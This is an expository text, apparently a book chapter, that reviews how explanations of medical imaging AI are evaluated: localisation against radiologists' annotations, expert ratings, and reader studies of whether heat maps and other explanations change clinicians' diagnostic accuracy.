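A CT or MRI scan is a stack of images, called slices, so a map has to pick out the right slice as well as the right place on it. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks on breast MRI, chest CT and knee MRI. One was a standard three-dimensional convolutional network explained with Grad-CAM. The other was a transformer that analyses each slice and then combines the results. The transformer's maps show its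 attention weights, the numbers that set how much each slice and each patch of a slice contributes to the next step of the calculation.

A radiologist with five years of experience graded 50 maps per network from each type of scan, without being told which network had produced them. He judged whether each map highlighted the slice or slices containing the lesion and whether it pointed accurately to the lesion's core.

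| Scan | Right slice, convolutional network | Right slice, transformer | Lesion's core, convolutional network | Lesion's core, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Chest CT | 14 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Total | 37 of 150 | 136 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 57 of 150 |

The convolutional network classified the breast and chest scans well, with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.92, against 0.94 and 0.95 for the transformer. The difference on the chest scans was not statistically significant. On the knee scans it did much worse, 0.69 against 0.85. Although the network separated malignant from benign lung nodules well, none of its 50 Grad-CAM maps for the chest scans pointed to the core of the nodule. Either it was using something else in the scan, or the three-dimensional maps were too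 coarse or too unfaithful to show what it used.

The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it changed the network and the explanation method together. Another result suggests that the network has some influence on the maps. Müller-Franzes and colleagues replaced the part of the transformer that processes each slice with an ordinary convolutional network, but kept the attention mechanism that combines the slices. The AUROC on the breast scans stayed about the same, at 0.93, but the maps looked less focused.

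Müller-Franzes and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no grades from a single radiologist are subjective, and that they lacked the resources to recruit more raters or to outline every lesion and measure overlap. The gap between 37 and 136 is too large for a second radiologist's grades to reverse. The count of 57 is less secure, since radiologists could reasonably differ over how close to the core a map must be. The knee results show how much the criterion matters, since the transformer's maps identified the right slice 47 times out of 50 but the tear itself only three times.

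### When the experts disagree

A reference annotation depends on who draws it. Suppose two radiologists each outline 100 squares of a chest film, and 60 of those squares appear in both outlines. If a heat map matches the first radiologist's outline exactly, its score depends on how the researchers build the reference.

| Reference | Size in squares | Overlap with the map |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist's outline | 100 | 1.00 |
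| Second radiologist's outline | 100 | 0.43 |
| Squares marked by both | 60 | 0.60 |
| Squares marked by either | 140 | 0.71 |

Disagreement of this size is normal for chest films. In the benchmark by Saporta and colleagues, the radiologists' best average overlap with the reference was 0.720, for an enlarged heart. They agreed much better on general location, with a hit rate above 0.9 for four findings. This is one reason Saporta and colleagues recommend reporting both measures.

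It may also explain why the maps beat the radiologists on two findings, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and lung tissue filled with fluid or other material (consolidation). Both can fade gradually into healthy lung. If radiologists place the border differently, a large smooth blob in roughly the right area may overlap with the reference better than another radiologist's careful outline. The maps' advantage disappeared when the measure was the hit rate, which ignores borders.

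Experts sometimes disagree about where the lesion is, not just about its edges. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, asked two radiologists, each with over 20 years of experience, to draw boxes around the cancers in 856 cases. Both knew that every case contained a biopsy-confirmed cancer, and they could consult the pathology reports, but they still disagreed about the location in 54 cases.

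Jiang and colleagues compared the boxes with maps from two networks, GMIC and GLAM, which produce a heat map as part of their own calculation. In the 54 disputed cases, GMIC's map agreed with at least one radiologist 47 times and GLAM's 45 times. They suggest that the networks could help to resolve such disputes. But when the radiologists marked different places, a map could count as a success by matching either one, and a map that coloured both places would count without helping to resolve the dispute. In some of their examples, GLAM's map also coloured the healthy breast. A better test would establish which radiologist was right in each case and count how often the map agreed with that one.

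The networks also performed worse on cases where the radiologists agreed poorly. Jiang and colleagues grouped the films by how closely the two radiologists' boxes matched. GMIC detected 95.5 percent of the cancers in the group with nearly perfect agreement and 90.8 percent in the group with poor agreement. GLAM's detection rate fell from 93.2 to 87.5 percent. Excluding disputed films from a benchmark to obtain a clean reference will therefore tend to remove the films on which the model is weakest and a radiologist would most want a trustworthy map.

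The same paper also compares the two networks' heat maps with each other. Their similarity fell from 0.961 to 0.947 as the radiologists' agreement declined, so the networks differed slightly more on the harder films. The abstract reports this result as similarity between the heat maps and the radiologists' annotations, highest where the radiologists agreed best, but the formulas and the results table compare the networks' maps. One of the two similarity measures compares histograms, which count how many pixels have each value regardless of position, so a map that coloured the upper left of a breast could perfectly match one that coloured the lower right.

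### Findings without a clear outline

Even experts who agree completely cannot outline some signs of disease, because the sign is a relation between structures. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, whose head appears in a photograph of the retina as a pale disc with a depression, the cup, at its centre. The cup grows as the disease progresses, so doctors estimate the damage from the ratio of the cup's diameter to the disc's. Experts can outline the cup and the disc, but not the ratio. A network that measured this ratio might respond to the edge of the cup, the edge of the disc or the ring of tissue between them, and it is unclear which of these a correct heat map should highlight.

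Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, divided the picture into the background and sectors of the disc. Rather than score single images, they asked which region was most often the most important to a network across many images. The result can be compared with the regions that doctors generally rely on. They trained 20 networks, five of each of four designs, on 739 retinal photographs and applied nine attribution methods.

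The maps generally disagreed with standard medical criteria. The background and the sectors of the disc toward the nose and the temple were especially influential, each with an average probability of about 15 to 28 percent of being the most important region. The maps also disagreed with each other, though those from networks of the same design agreed to some extent. Sigut and colleagues conclude that the most relevant areas can be very unintuitive, which may make the maps less useful as explanations.

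The networks were not necessarily wrong. The diagnoses for the photographs from the researchers' own hospital were based partly on visual field tests or another kind of scan. A network trained on these diagnoses could in principle learn a sign of glaucoma that doctors do not look for in photographs. It could also learn a quirk of the camera or the patient group. Either would appear as colour in an unexpected place on the heat map, and both would score equally badly against medical criteria.

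The lack of a clear outline does not fully explain the poor agreement in eye disease. Diabetic retinopathy produces distinct spots on the retina that a clinician can mark, yet Van Craenendonck and colleagues found significant disparities between heat maps and clinicians' annotations when they evaluated ten attribution methods for the disease, as cited by Sigut and colleagues.

Facial expressions raise a similar difficulty. Psychologists describe them with the Facial Action Coding System, which divides an expression into action units, each a visible movement such as a wrinkled nose. The system defines which movements are present, but comparing a heat map with them requires a region of the face. Researchers can use a program to locate 68 landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, and draw a region around the ones that belong to each action unit. They then calculate the share of the map's positive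 importance that falls inside the region, much as in the tetromino experiments.

The value depends on how tightly the annotator draws the region. If a map spreads its importance evenly over the picture, a box covering 40 percent of it gives 0.40, while a polygon fitted to the nose and covering 10 percent gives 0.10, even though the map is equally uninformative in both cases. When researchers applied both kinds of region to the same network, the boxes gave higher values overall, and only the boxes ever captured more than half of the importance on average.

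Action units also occur together. A broad smile lifts the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth, so a network can recognise lifted cheeks from the mouth. A faithful heat map would then highlight the mouth instead of the region marked for the cheeks. A coder would call this the wrong evidence, although it gives the right answer for most smiles and fails only when one movement occurs without the other.

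### Following the eyes

Eye tracking can provide a reference without anyone having to annotate the images. In *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions*, Duong, Johny and colleagues (2024) recorded where 22 clinicians specialising in genetics and 22 people without clinical training looked as they examined 16 photographs of faces. Ten showed people with different genetic conditions, such as Down syndrome, and six showed unaffected people. Participants had to say whether each person was affected and, if so, by what condition. The clinicians correctly judged whether the person was affected 85.6 percent of the time, and the others 76.9 percent.

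Duong and colleagues also trained a network to recognise the ten conditions and computed occlusion maps for it. The network separated affected from unaffected people without error and correctly labelled 13 of the 16 photographs. The researchers excluded one badly misclassified photograph from the comparison, leaving nine affected faces. For each face, they averaged the gaze of the clinicians who had recognised that the person was affected.

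An occlusion map usually has positive values over much of the picture, while a gaze map is mostly blank. To make the comparison fair, Duong and colleagues raised the threshold on the occlusion map until it covered about as many pixels as the gaze map. The average overlap was 0.15, and it fell to 0.10 when they kept only the areas where the clinicians looked most. The gaze maps of clinicians and non-clinicians who had judged the faces correctly were much more similar to each other, with overlaps of 0.47 and 0.34.

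The comparison between people followed a slightly different procedure, as it used all 16 photographs and did not match the number of pixels. But the difference is large, and the results differed in the same direction on a second measure, which compares the maps as probability distributions. It seems safe to say that the occlusion maps highlighted different parts of the face from those the clinicians looked at.

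A low overlap needs a baseline, however. Two unrelated maps that each cover a fraction $c$ of a picture at random share about $c^2$ of it and together cover $2c-c^2$, so their overlap is about

$$\frac{c^2}{2c-c^2}=\frac{c}{2-c}$$

If both maps cover a quarter of the picture, chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.14. An overlap of 0.15 could therefore mean weak agreement, no agreement, or less overlap than chance would produce, depending on how much of each face the maps cover.

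The occlusion maps and the gaze data may also measure different things. The maps show what raised the network's score for a particular condition. Clinicians were counted as successful if they noticed that the person had some condition, even if they could not name it, and often they could not. For the face with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, 21 clinicians correctly judged that the person was affected, but only three identified the syndrome. Most of the gaze data for that face therefore reflects how people decide that something is unusual, while the occlusion map reflects what distinguishes this syndrome from nine others and from an unaffected face.

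Gaze is an indirect record of the evidence a person uses. People look at the eyes of almost any face, whether or not the eyes help with the diagnosis, so Duong and colleagues removed the patterns common to all the pictures. A clinician may also look at a feature for a long time and then dismiss it, or take in an obvious one at a glance. When Duong and colleagues examined the areas with known signs of each condition, they found no pattern of looking that distinguished the groups of participants. If gaze at the diagnostic features does not separate experts from lay people, agreement with the experts' gaze is a doubtful standard for a network.

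### Training a network to agree with the annotations

Instead of checking the maps after training, developers can use the annotations during training to push the maps into the right place. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, did this with a public collection of chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. Training normally adjusts a network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Faruqui and Dubey added a second term:

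$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bce}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{exp}}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. For each diseased film with boxes, the program also computes a Grad-CAM map, keeps the top half of its values, and compares their position with the boxes. The second term penalises a map whose strong values are not concentrated inside the boxes, and the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first.

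Faruqui and Dubey trained 224 networks to compare seven versions of the penalty, plus ordinary training, at four strengths on seven diseases. They judged the maps by how much of the annotated area they reached (annotation coverage) and how much of each map lay within that area (saliency precision). They report that the penalty consistently improved the agreement between maps and boxes while accuracy stayed comparable. Changing the penalty's strength improved one aspect of the agreement but worsened another.

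They call this agreement "spatial faithfulness", but it measures plausibility, because the boxes record the radiologists' evidence. The gain shows that training moved the maps closer to the boxes. It doesn't necessarily show that the network's reliance changed in the same way, because the penalty acts on the Grad-CAM map and not directly on the pixels that the network uses.

A network could satisfy the penalty while keeping a shortcut, because each cell of a Grad-CAM map combines information from a wide area of the film. Suppose the hospital's marker adds 2 points to the pneumonia score through a cell in the corner, where the penalty discourages strong values. Training might make the network ignore the marker, as the developer wants. It might instead change the earlier layers so that they carry the marker's signal to a cell over the lung, where it adds the same 2 points. The map would then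 colour the cloudy patch and the accuracy would be unchanged, so the radiologist could no longer see that the network was still using the marker.

The design leaves other gaps. The penalty ignores the lower half of the map's values, so weak influences outside the boxes can remain. It also does not apply to healthy films, so the network could learn from them to treat the absence of a marker as a sign of health. The boxes are coarse, as Faruqui and Dubey acknowledge, and may contain much normal tissue. A shortcut inside a box, such as a drainage tube, would get no penalty.

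Training on annotations may well make some networks rely more on the diseased tissue, but finding out requires an intervention. A developer could paint over the marker on the same set of films before and after the extra training, and measure how far the pneumonia score falls each time. If it used to fall by 0.6 and now falls by 0.05, the network has largely stopped using the marker. If it still falls by 0.6 while the map shows only the lung, the training has hidden the shortcut without removing it. The developer could also compare both versions of the network on films from a hospital where the marker has no connection with pneumonia, a check that does not depend on heat maps.

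## What experts say when asked to judge explanations

Experts mark the evidence for reference annotations without seeing a heat map, but researchers can also show them a finished explanation and ask for their opinion. This takes less work than outlining lesions, and it suits written reports and counterfactual images as well as heat maps, but it is still uncommon. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2026) classified 387 studies of ultrasound models and found that experts had assessed the explanations in only 10. In 280, they found an explanation but no evaluation of it. They worked mainly from titles, abstracts and keywords, so they probably missed some evaluations.

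### What each kind of question records

Most studies use rating scales. For example, a radiologist sees a chest film, the model's diagnosis and the heat map, then rates a statement such as "this map helps me understand the prediction" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The rating measures her impression of the map, which may be more favorable simply because she agrees with the diagnosis.

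In a ranking, an expert puts several explanations of the same prediction in order. This avoids the problem of some experts giving everything high marks, but one map will still rank first even if all of them are useless.

Researchers can record experts' reasons through interviews or through think-aloud sessions, in which participants describe their thoughts as they work. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) recommends think-aloud sessions for following clinicians' reasoning and finding faults in the software. A radiologist might say, for example, that she rated a map 2 because it coloured a rib.

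A comprehension task has a right answer. Asking a radiologist which region the map marks as most important tests whether she can read the map, and she can pass even if the map is unfaithful. A harder task is to predict whether the model would still answer "pneumonia" if the hospital's marker were covered. The researcher can check the radiologist's prediction by running the model, so this task tests her understanding of the model itself.

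### Fifty-one studies of medical images

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They rejected 90 papers at the last stage because no health professional had judged the explanations, and kept 51 studies. Of these, 37 used attribution methods, 11 used examples such as similar cases or counterfactual images, and six used concepts. The median study had 10 clinicians.

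The review sorts the outcomes into six kinds. For each, it counts only the studies that measured the outcome explicitly, for instance with a trust questionnaire.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical utility | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
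| Preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Safety here means that explanations make clinicians less likely to accept a wrong answer from the model. Safety has the fewest studies and the worst results. The row on decisions comes largely from experiments that measured accuracy, which need to be treated separately.

"Positive" has a different meaning in each row. For preference, it means that clinicians clearly favoured one method, even if they thought little of all of them. For understanding, it usually means high ratings, but 20 of the studies had no comparison condition, so their ratings cannot show that the explanation improved anything. For trust, it means that trust rose, but a good explanation should lower a radiologist's trust in a model that relies on the hospital's marker.

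Two results for understanding were negative. In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians found the explanations harder to understand as the researchers added detail. The other negative result came from prostate MRI.

### How exact the review's counts are

Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies at low risk of bias. They used a standard five-criterion checklist, then adjusted the ratings for sample size. Studies with fewer than 10 clinicians were rated high risk, and those with 10 to 19 could be rated moderate at best. Ud Din and colleagues call these thresholds somewhat arbitrary. The median number of clinicians was 10, so up to 25 studies may have fallen below the first threshold, and some of them may have been rated high risk only because of their sample size.

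A small sample makes an average imprecise, but doesn't by itself make it biased. If ten radiologists' scores average 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1, the true average could plausibly lie anywhere from 3.0 to 4.4, which is a good reason to ignore small differences between methods. But a blinded experiment with nine radiologists isn't necessarily more biased than a questionnaire with 97 respondents, which the review placed in the low-risk group.

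The review also has some minor inconsistencies. It covers 51 studies, but its risk ratings (31 high, 13 moderate and eight low) and its counts of study designs each add up to 52. According to the text, the 97 respondents judged Grad-CAM, but the table of methods lists SHAP and LIME for the same study. An error of one or two would not change the contrast between 25 of 33 for understanding and 2 of 6 for safety.

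Ud Din and colleagues used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an additional check on all the records, and to screen 120 full texts and extract data from them. A second person verified every full-text decision. The researchers acknowledge that the model's extractions may still have influenced their interpretation.

### What the studies leave out

An earlier survey, *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025), found similar weaknesses in 42 medical papers from 2018 to 2023, which covered all kinds of data. In 29 of them, the researchers had not tested whether their results were statistically significant, and none had registered a plan in advance. Participants made a decision about a patient in 18 papers and did only proxy tasks, such as rating an explanation's quality, in the other 24.

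Sixteen papers evaluated an explanation without comparing it to anything. The survey's breakdown lists only two that compared an AI system with and without an explanation, the comparison that isolates the explanation's effect. Twenty-one papers reported a positive effect and 14 a mixed one.

Many papers also leave out details that readers need to interpret the ratings. For 29 papers, Babakov and colleagues could not tell where the study took place, and 38 papers did not discuss whether participants were paid. Half of the papers described the study's interface only in words, so readers cannot see what the clinicians saw when they gave their scores.

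The wording of the questions also causes problems. Babakov and colleagues criticise one questionnaire for asking about clinical relevance twice in similar terms, once for the prediction and once for its explanation. The second item also asked two things at once, whether the explanation was clear and whether it was reasonable, so a radiologist who found a map clear but medically absurd could not answer it properly.

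Who made the explanation and who rates it also matter. In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, specialists gave the highest plausibility ratings to a method the researchers had just invented. *Explainable neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence for automated interpretation of corneal topography* gives an average rating of 4.8 out of 5 for a system's written reports. The two raters were the specialists who had decided the correct diagnoses for the data. They agreed closely with each other, but a system that reproduced their own diagnoses had an obvious advantage.

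### Feeling informed and being informed

For *Translating the machine* (2025), Wysocki, Mak and colleagues interviewed 27 clinicians about AI analyses of retinal scans, meant to detect eye damage from cancer drugs. The group consisted of ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists, though Ud Din and colleagues describe them as ophthalmologists. According to the review, the clinicians' comprehension varied across six types of output, and they often overestimated their understanding.

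If participants felt they understood the explanations better than they did, the high ratings for understanding in other studies may be inflated too. The review relies heavily on this gap between felt and measured understanding, but the original abstract does not mention it and describes only interviews with rating-scale questions. The abstract's main finding is about trust, which explanations raised when the AI's output matched expert opinion. In complex cases where the AI was wrong, explanations appropriately lowered experienced clinicians' trust, but less experienced clinicians gave mixed responses. Counting only increased trust as a success would miss the benefit to experienced clinicians.

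This pattern also suggests why an expert's judgement of an explanation is hard to interpret. The experienced clinicians may have rejected the wrong outputs because they could read the scans themselves. The less experienced clinicians needed a warning more, but the explanations did not reliably provide one.

### Prostate scans and the radiologist's own reading

In *Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly by Radiologists?*, Gulum, Trombley and colleagues (2024) asked ten radiologists to look for lesions in prostate MRI scans, with and without heat maps, and to rate the maps from 1 to 5. They tested five common attribution methods and four that also estimate how uncertain the explanation is.

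The ratings of attribution methods varied more than the review suggests when it summarises them as poor on every dimension. BayLIME, a version of LIME that includes uncertainty, scored 4.0 for helping radiologists understand the model's classification and 3.71 for making them confident in it. Among the five common methods, the radiologists found DeepLIFT the most useful and SHAP the least, but their detection of lesions improved with both. These differences are uncertain because each radiologist saw only four scans per method, but they don't support the assumption that the map radiologists like best helps them most.

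In their comments, the radiologists said they were reassured when a map marked a lesion they had already found. They wanted the map to cover the whole lesion before they felt confident in the classification, but covering half was enough to justify the classification. They rated maps lower when they highlighted prostatitis, an inflammation of the prostate, instead of the lesion. Some also valued maps that drew their attention to a lesion they had missed.

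These criteria compare the map with the anatomy, so they measure plausibility and, in the last case, usefulness. If the model had mistaken prostatitis for cancer, a faithful map would have highlighted the prostatitis and received a low rating for it.

For contrast, the review cites *Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI* (Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2023), whose model explains its classification with features from PI-RADS, the scoring system that radiologists use for prostate MRI. Ud Din and colleagues report that seven radiologists responded well to these concept-based explanations, in both understanding and trust, and infer that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one.

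That may be right, but the two experiments differed in their models and designs as well as their explanations, and seven participants is too few by the review's own rule. Radiologists are also likely to find an explanation in PI-RADS terms sensible because their own reports use the same vocabulary, so their approval does not show that the model reached its answer through the features those terms describe.

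The prostate evidence may also be weaker than it looks, because three publications from the same group may share some of the same readings. The group published two papers in 2022, which the review counts as separate studies. One covered the five common methods, and the other, *Evaluating Uncertainty-Based Deep Learning Explanations for Prostate Lesion Detection* (Trombley, Gulum and colleagues, 2022), covered the four with uncertainty. The 2024 article covers the same nine methods and, like the paper on uncertainty, reports an improvement in detection of up to 20 percent.

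### Counterfactual images and lay participants

Ud Din and colleagues consider a 2022 experiment by Mertes, Huber and colleagues the most rigorous in their review. The experimenters calculated the sample size they needed in advance and randomly assigned 118 participants to see counterfactual images, LIME maps or layer-wise relevance propagation maps. The counterfactual group gave higher ratings for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Ud Din and colleagues call this the strongest evidence for example-based explanations.

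However, the participants were not medical experts, and the original paper's title describes the method as being for "medical non-experts". The review mentions this once as a limitation but still counts all 118 participants among its 861 clinicians. It was supposed to include only studies in which health professionals judged the explanations. The review also lists the experiment as evidence of what clinicians prefer, although each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so nobody compared different kinds.

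Lay ratings could differ from expert ratings in either direction. A counterfactual image might help lay people more, since they do not know what a diseased scan looks like. They would also be less likely to notice an artefact from the image generator, which a radiologist might find disqualifying. The experiment is good evidence of what lay people like, but it does not show what radiologists prefer.

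### Heat maps, boxes, reports and a chatbot

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, compared eight kinds of explanation for chest X-rays, along with no explanation. They describe their 33 participants as physicians, though 15 percent were medical students and only 12 percent specialised in radiology. Participants rated each format from 1 to 5 on whether it was understandable, was complete, would speed up diagnosis, and could be used in practice.

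| Explanation | Understandable | Complete | Speed | Practical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heat map | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box around the finding | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Chatbot | 3.67 | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

Participants rated the heat map lower than no explanation at all on everything except completeness. The box and the report did better, perhaps because they look like what radiologists already produce. A box shows less than a heat map about how importance varies across the film, so participants evidently weren't giving higher ratings for more detail about the model.

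Another survey found more favourable views of heat maps. *Clinicians want AI to show its work*, published by Health Imaging, reports on a survey of 133 radiologists and neurologists about an AI system that sorts brain MRI scans into normal and abnormal. They were more inclined to trust the system when they received information about how it reached its decisions, especially a heat map. The two surveys covered different specialists and different scans, and they measured different things. A clinician may trust a system more because it offers a heat map and still find the map hard to understand.

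Wagner and Schlippe also showed each participant one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis per format. Across all formats, half of the participants trusted the incorrect diagnoses. With the favourite combination of box and report, 32 percent of the participants' diagnoses were wrong and another 20 percent were partly wrong. High ratings for a format did not mean it protected people from the AI's mistakes.

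The survey could show which explanation format participants liked, but not whether an explanation was faithful, because in some cases no single model had produced both the diagnosis and the explanation. Wagner and Schlippe assembled some of the combinations themselves from separate sources, and they knew of no published system that could produce a box together with a chatbot's answers. In one of their illustrations, the AI diagnoses atelectasis, but the report meant to explain this describes a small pneumothorax (air around the lung) and otherwise clear lungs.

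### What approval can establish

Experts are the right people to judge whether an explanation is legible and uses terms that make sense in their work. The radiologists in the prostate study disliked noisy maps and preferred colours laid over the scan to a separate picture. Developers can act on such comments immediately, and clinicians are unlikely to use a format they find confusing, however faithful it is.

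Disapproval can also be informative when it comes with a reason. A developer can test the complaint about prostatitis by running the model on scans that show inflammation but no cancer, and checking whether it reports lesions. If it does, the fault is at least partly in the model; otherwise, it is most likely in the maps.

Approval says little about faithfulness because experts may approve of unfaithful maps almost as often as faithful ones. Suppose half of a set of maps are faithful, and radiologists approve of 80 percent of the faithful maps and 70 percent of the others. The probability that an approved map is faithful is then

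$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.7}\approx 0.53$$

Approval raised the probability from 50 to 53 percent. Asking a thousand radiologists instead of ten would measure the two approval rates more precisely, but it would not increase the difference between them.

Researchers could estimate how far apart the rates are by running a rating study that mixes real heat maps with maps from a network with scrambled weights, without telling the radiologists which are which. If both sets average about 4 out of 5, the ratings contain no information about what the network learned. If the real maps score clearly higher, the radiologists are responding to something that depends on training, although the network could still be relying on a shortcut that happens to lie over the diseased part of the lung.

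## Whether explanations improve experts' decisions

A radiologist may rate a heat map highly and still make the diagnosis she would have made without it. Researchers run reader studies to find out whether explanations improve diagnoses. Clinicians interpret a fixed set of images under different conditions, and the researchers count the correct answers.

### Isolating the effect of the explanation

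To test whether an explanation improves experts' decisions, researchers need to compare AI advice that includes the explanation with the same advice without it. If they compare explained advice with no AI at all, they can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

Jin and colleagues avoided this mistake in an experiment that Ud Din and colleagues rate at low risk of bias. Thirty-five neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with the prediction, and 88.5 percent with both. The middle figure shows that 5.2 of the 6 points gained came with the prediction. The 0.8 points gained after adding the heat map were not statistically significant.

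Even the right comparison can mislead if researchers report only one average. When the advice is correct, a convincing explanation can win over a doubtful radiologist. When the advice is wrong, the same explanation can increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. Suppose that an explanation adds $g$ points of accuracy when the AI is right and costs $c$ points when it is wrong. For an AI that is right with probability $p$,

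$$\text{net effect} = p\,g-(1-p)\,c$$

The following figures assume a gain of 4 points and a cost of 20.

| How often the AI is right | Contribution of right advice | Contribution of wrong advice | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +3.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 |
| 90% | +3.6 | −2.0 | +1.6 |
| 80% | +3.2 | −4.0 | −0.8 |
| 70% | +2.8 | −6.0 | −3.2 |

The explanation helps on balance only if the AI is right more than $c/(g+c)$ of the time, which is 83 percent here. So the same heat maps could improve radiologists' decisions at the hospital where the developers trained the model and worsen them at another where the model is less accurate.

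Researchers often include far more wrong advice than clinicians would meet in practice, because they need enough errors to study. The average result then applies only to that mix of correct and wrong advice. If the researchers report the effects of each separately, a hospital can weight them by its own AI's accuracy. This still assumes that people behave the same way when errors are rare, but a radiologist who sees the AI fail on every third film is probably more watchful than one who sees it fail once a week. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally, although missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

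### Heat maps added to a prediction

The neurosurgeons' small average improvement reflects both corrections and new errors. Ud Din and colleagues report that 31 percent of the decision changes prompted by the heat maps were incorrect. If every surgeon chose between two grades on all 25 scans, there were 875 readings, and an improvement of 0.8 points is a net gain of seven correct readings. That would fit only about 18 changed decisions, with 12 or 13 corrections and five or six new errors.

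The fixed order may have contributed to this. The surgeons had already committed themselves twice before they saw the heat map, which left little room for it to have an effect. On the other hand, a third look at a scan might improve accuracy even without the map.

Other trials of heat maps in the same review were also discouraging. Sixteen orthopaedists did no better when researchers added colour maps to the AI's predictions. In the breast cancer experiment, where 28 clinicians found detailed explanations harder to understand, researchers started with the AI's answer alone, then added confidence scores, a map of the tumour's location, and a more elaborate map with confidence scores. Diagnostic accuracy was lower with the added detail than with the answer alone, while trust did not change significantly. Doctors who are harder to persuade might have benefited from the added detail if it led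 them to ignore more of the AI's mistakes, but any such benefit was too small to prevent the fall in overall accuracy.

In the largest of these experiments, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not make them less likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their main counts because the researchers had designed the explanations by hand. This is partly an advantage for studying how people react, because a faulty attribution method can't have caused the result. An eye-tracking experiment suggests one reason the heat maps didn't help. Physicians looked at the explanations no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe, and a heat map is unlikely to reveal a mistake to someone who doesn't examine it.

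The problem may extend to other kinds of explanation. In an experiment with six clinicians, prototypes and scores for medical attributes increased their confidence in the model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. In another experiment, ten clinicians agreed with the AI on 86 percent of the cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. This shows how strong automation bias can be, but the figure combines all the explanation formats, so it doesn't show how much of the bias the explanations caused.

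The results are better for doctors who are not radiologists. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians eight chest X-rays with suggested findings and diagnoses. Some of the X-rays also had annotations showing where the condition was visible. Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that internal medicine and emergency physicians improved significantly with the annotations. Annotations probably help these doctors because they are less likely to have found the abnormality themselves. But as the title of Gaube and colleagues' paper indicates, the benefit is for correct advice, so the study provides an estimate of $g$ but not of $c$.

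### When the explanation can be wrong too

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens when an AI gives a wrong diagnosis with an accurate description of a chest X-ray, or a right diagnosis with a nonsensical one. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged whether the AI's suggested finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present in 80 X-rays. They saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: the suggested finding alone, with a Grad-CAM heat map, with a written explanation, and with both.

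The researchers chose the films so that the AI was right 70 percent of the time. They told participants that each condition used a different AI, but the same network classified all the films. Three radiologists rated the clinical correctness of every explanation from 1 to 7, a measure closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

The four conditions did not differ significantly when averaged over all the films, but differences appeared when the researchers separated right from wrong advice and better from worse explanations.

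| AI's advice | Better explanation | Worse explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Convinces people of a correct finding | Makes people doubt a correct finding |
| Wrong | Misleads people into accepting a false finding | Reveals the AI's mistake |

On one film, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave an explanation that the radiologists rated highly. Participants who saw the explanation were more inclined to agree with the mistake. On another film, the AI wrongly suggested a collapsed area of lung, and a poor explanation helped participants notice the error.

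When the quality of the explanation did not match the quality of the advice, people with heat maps were 4.9 points less accurate than people with no explanation. When the two matched, the combination of heat map and text did best, beating no explanation by 6.3 points, a heat map alone by 4.5, and text alone by 7.1.

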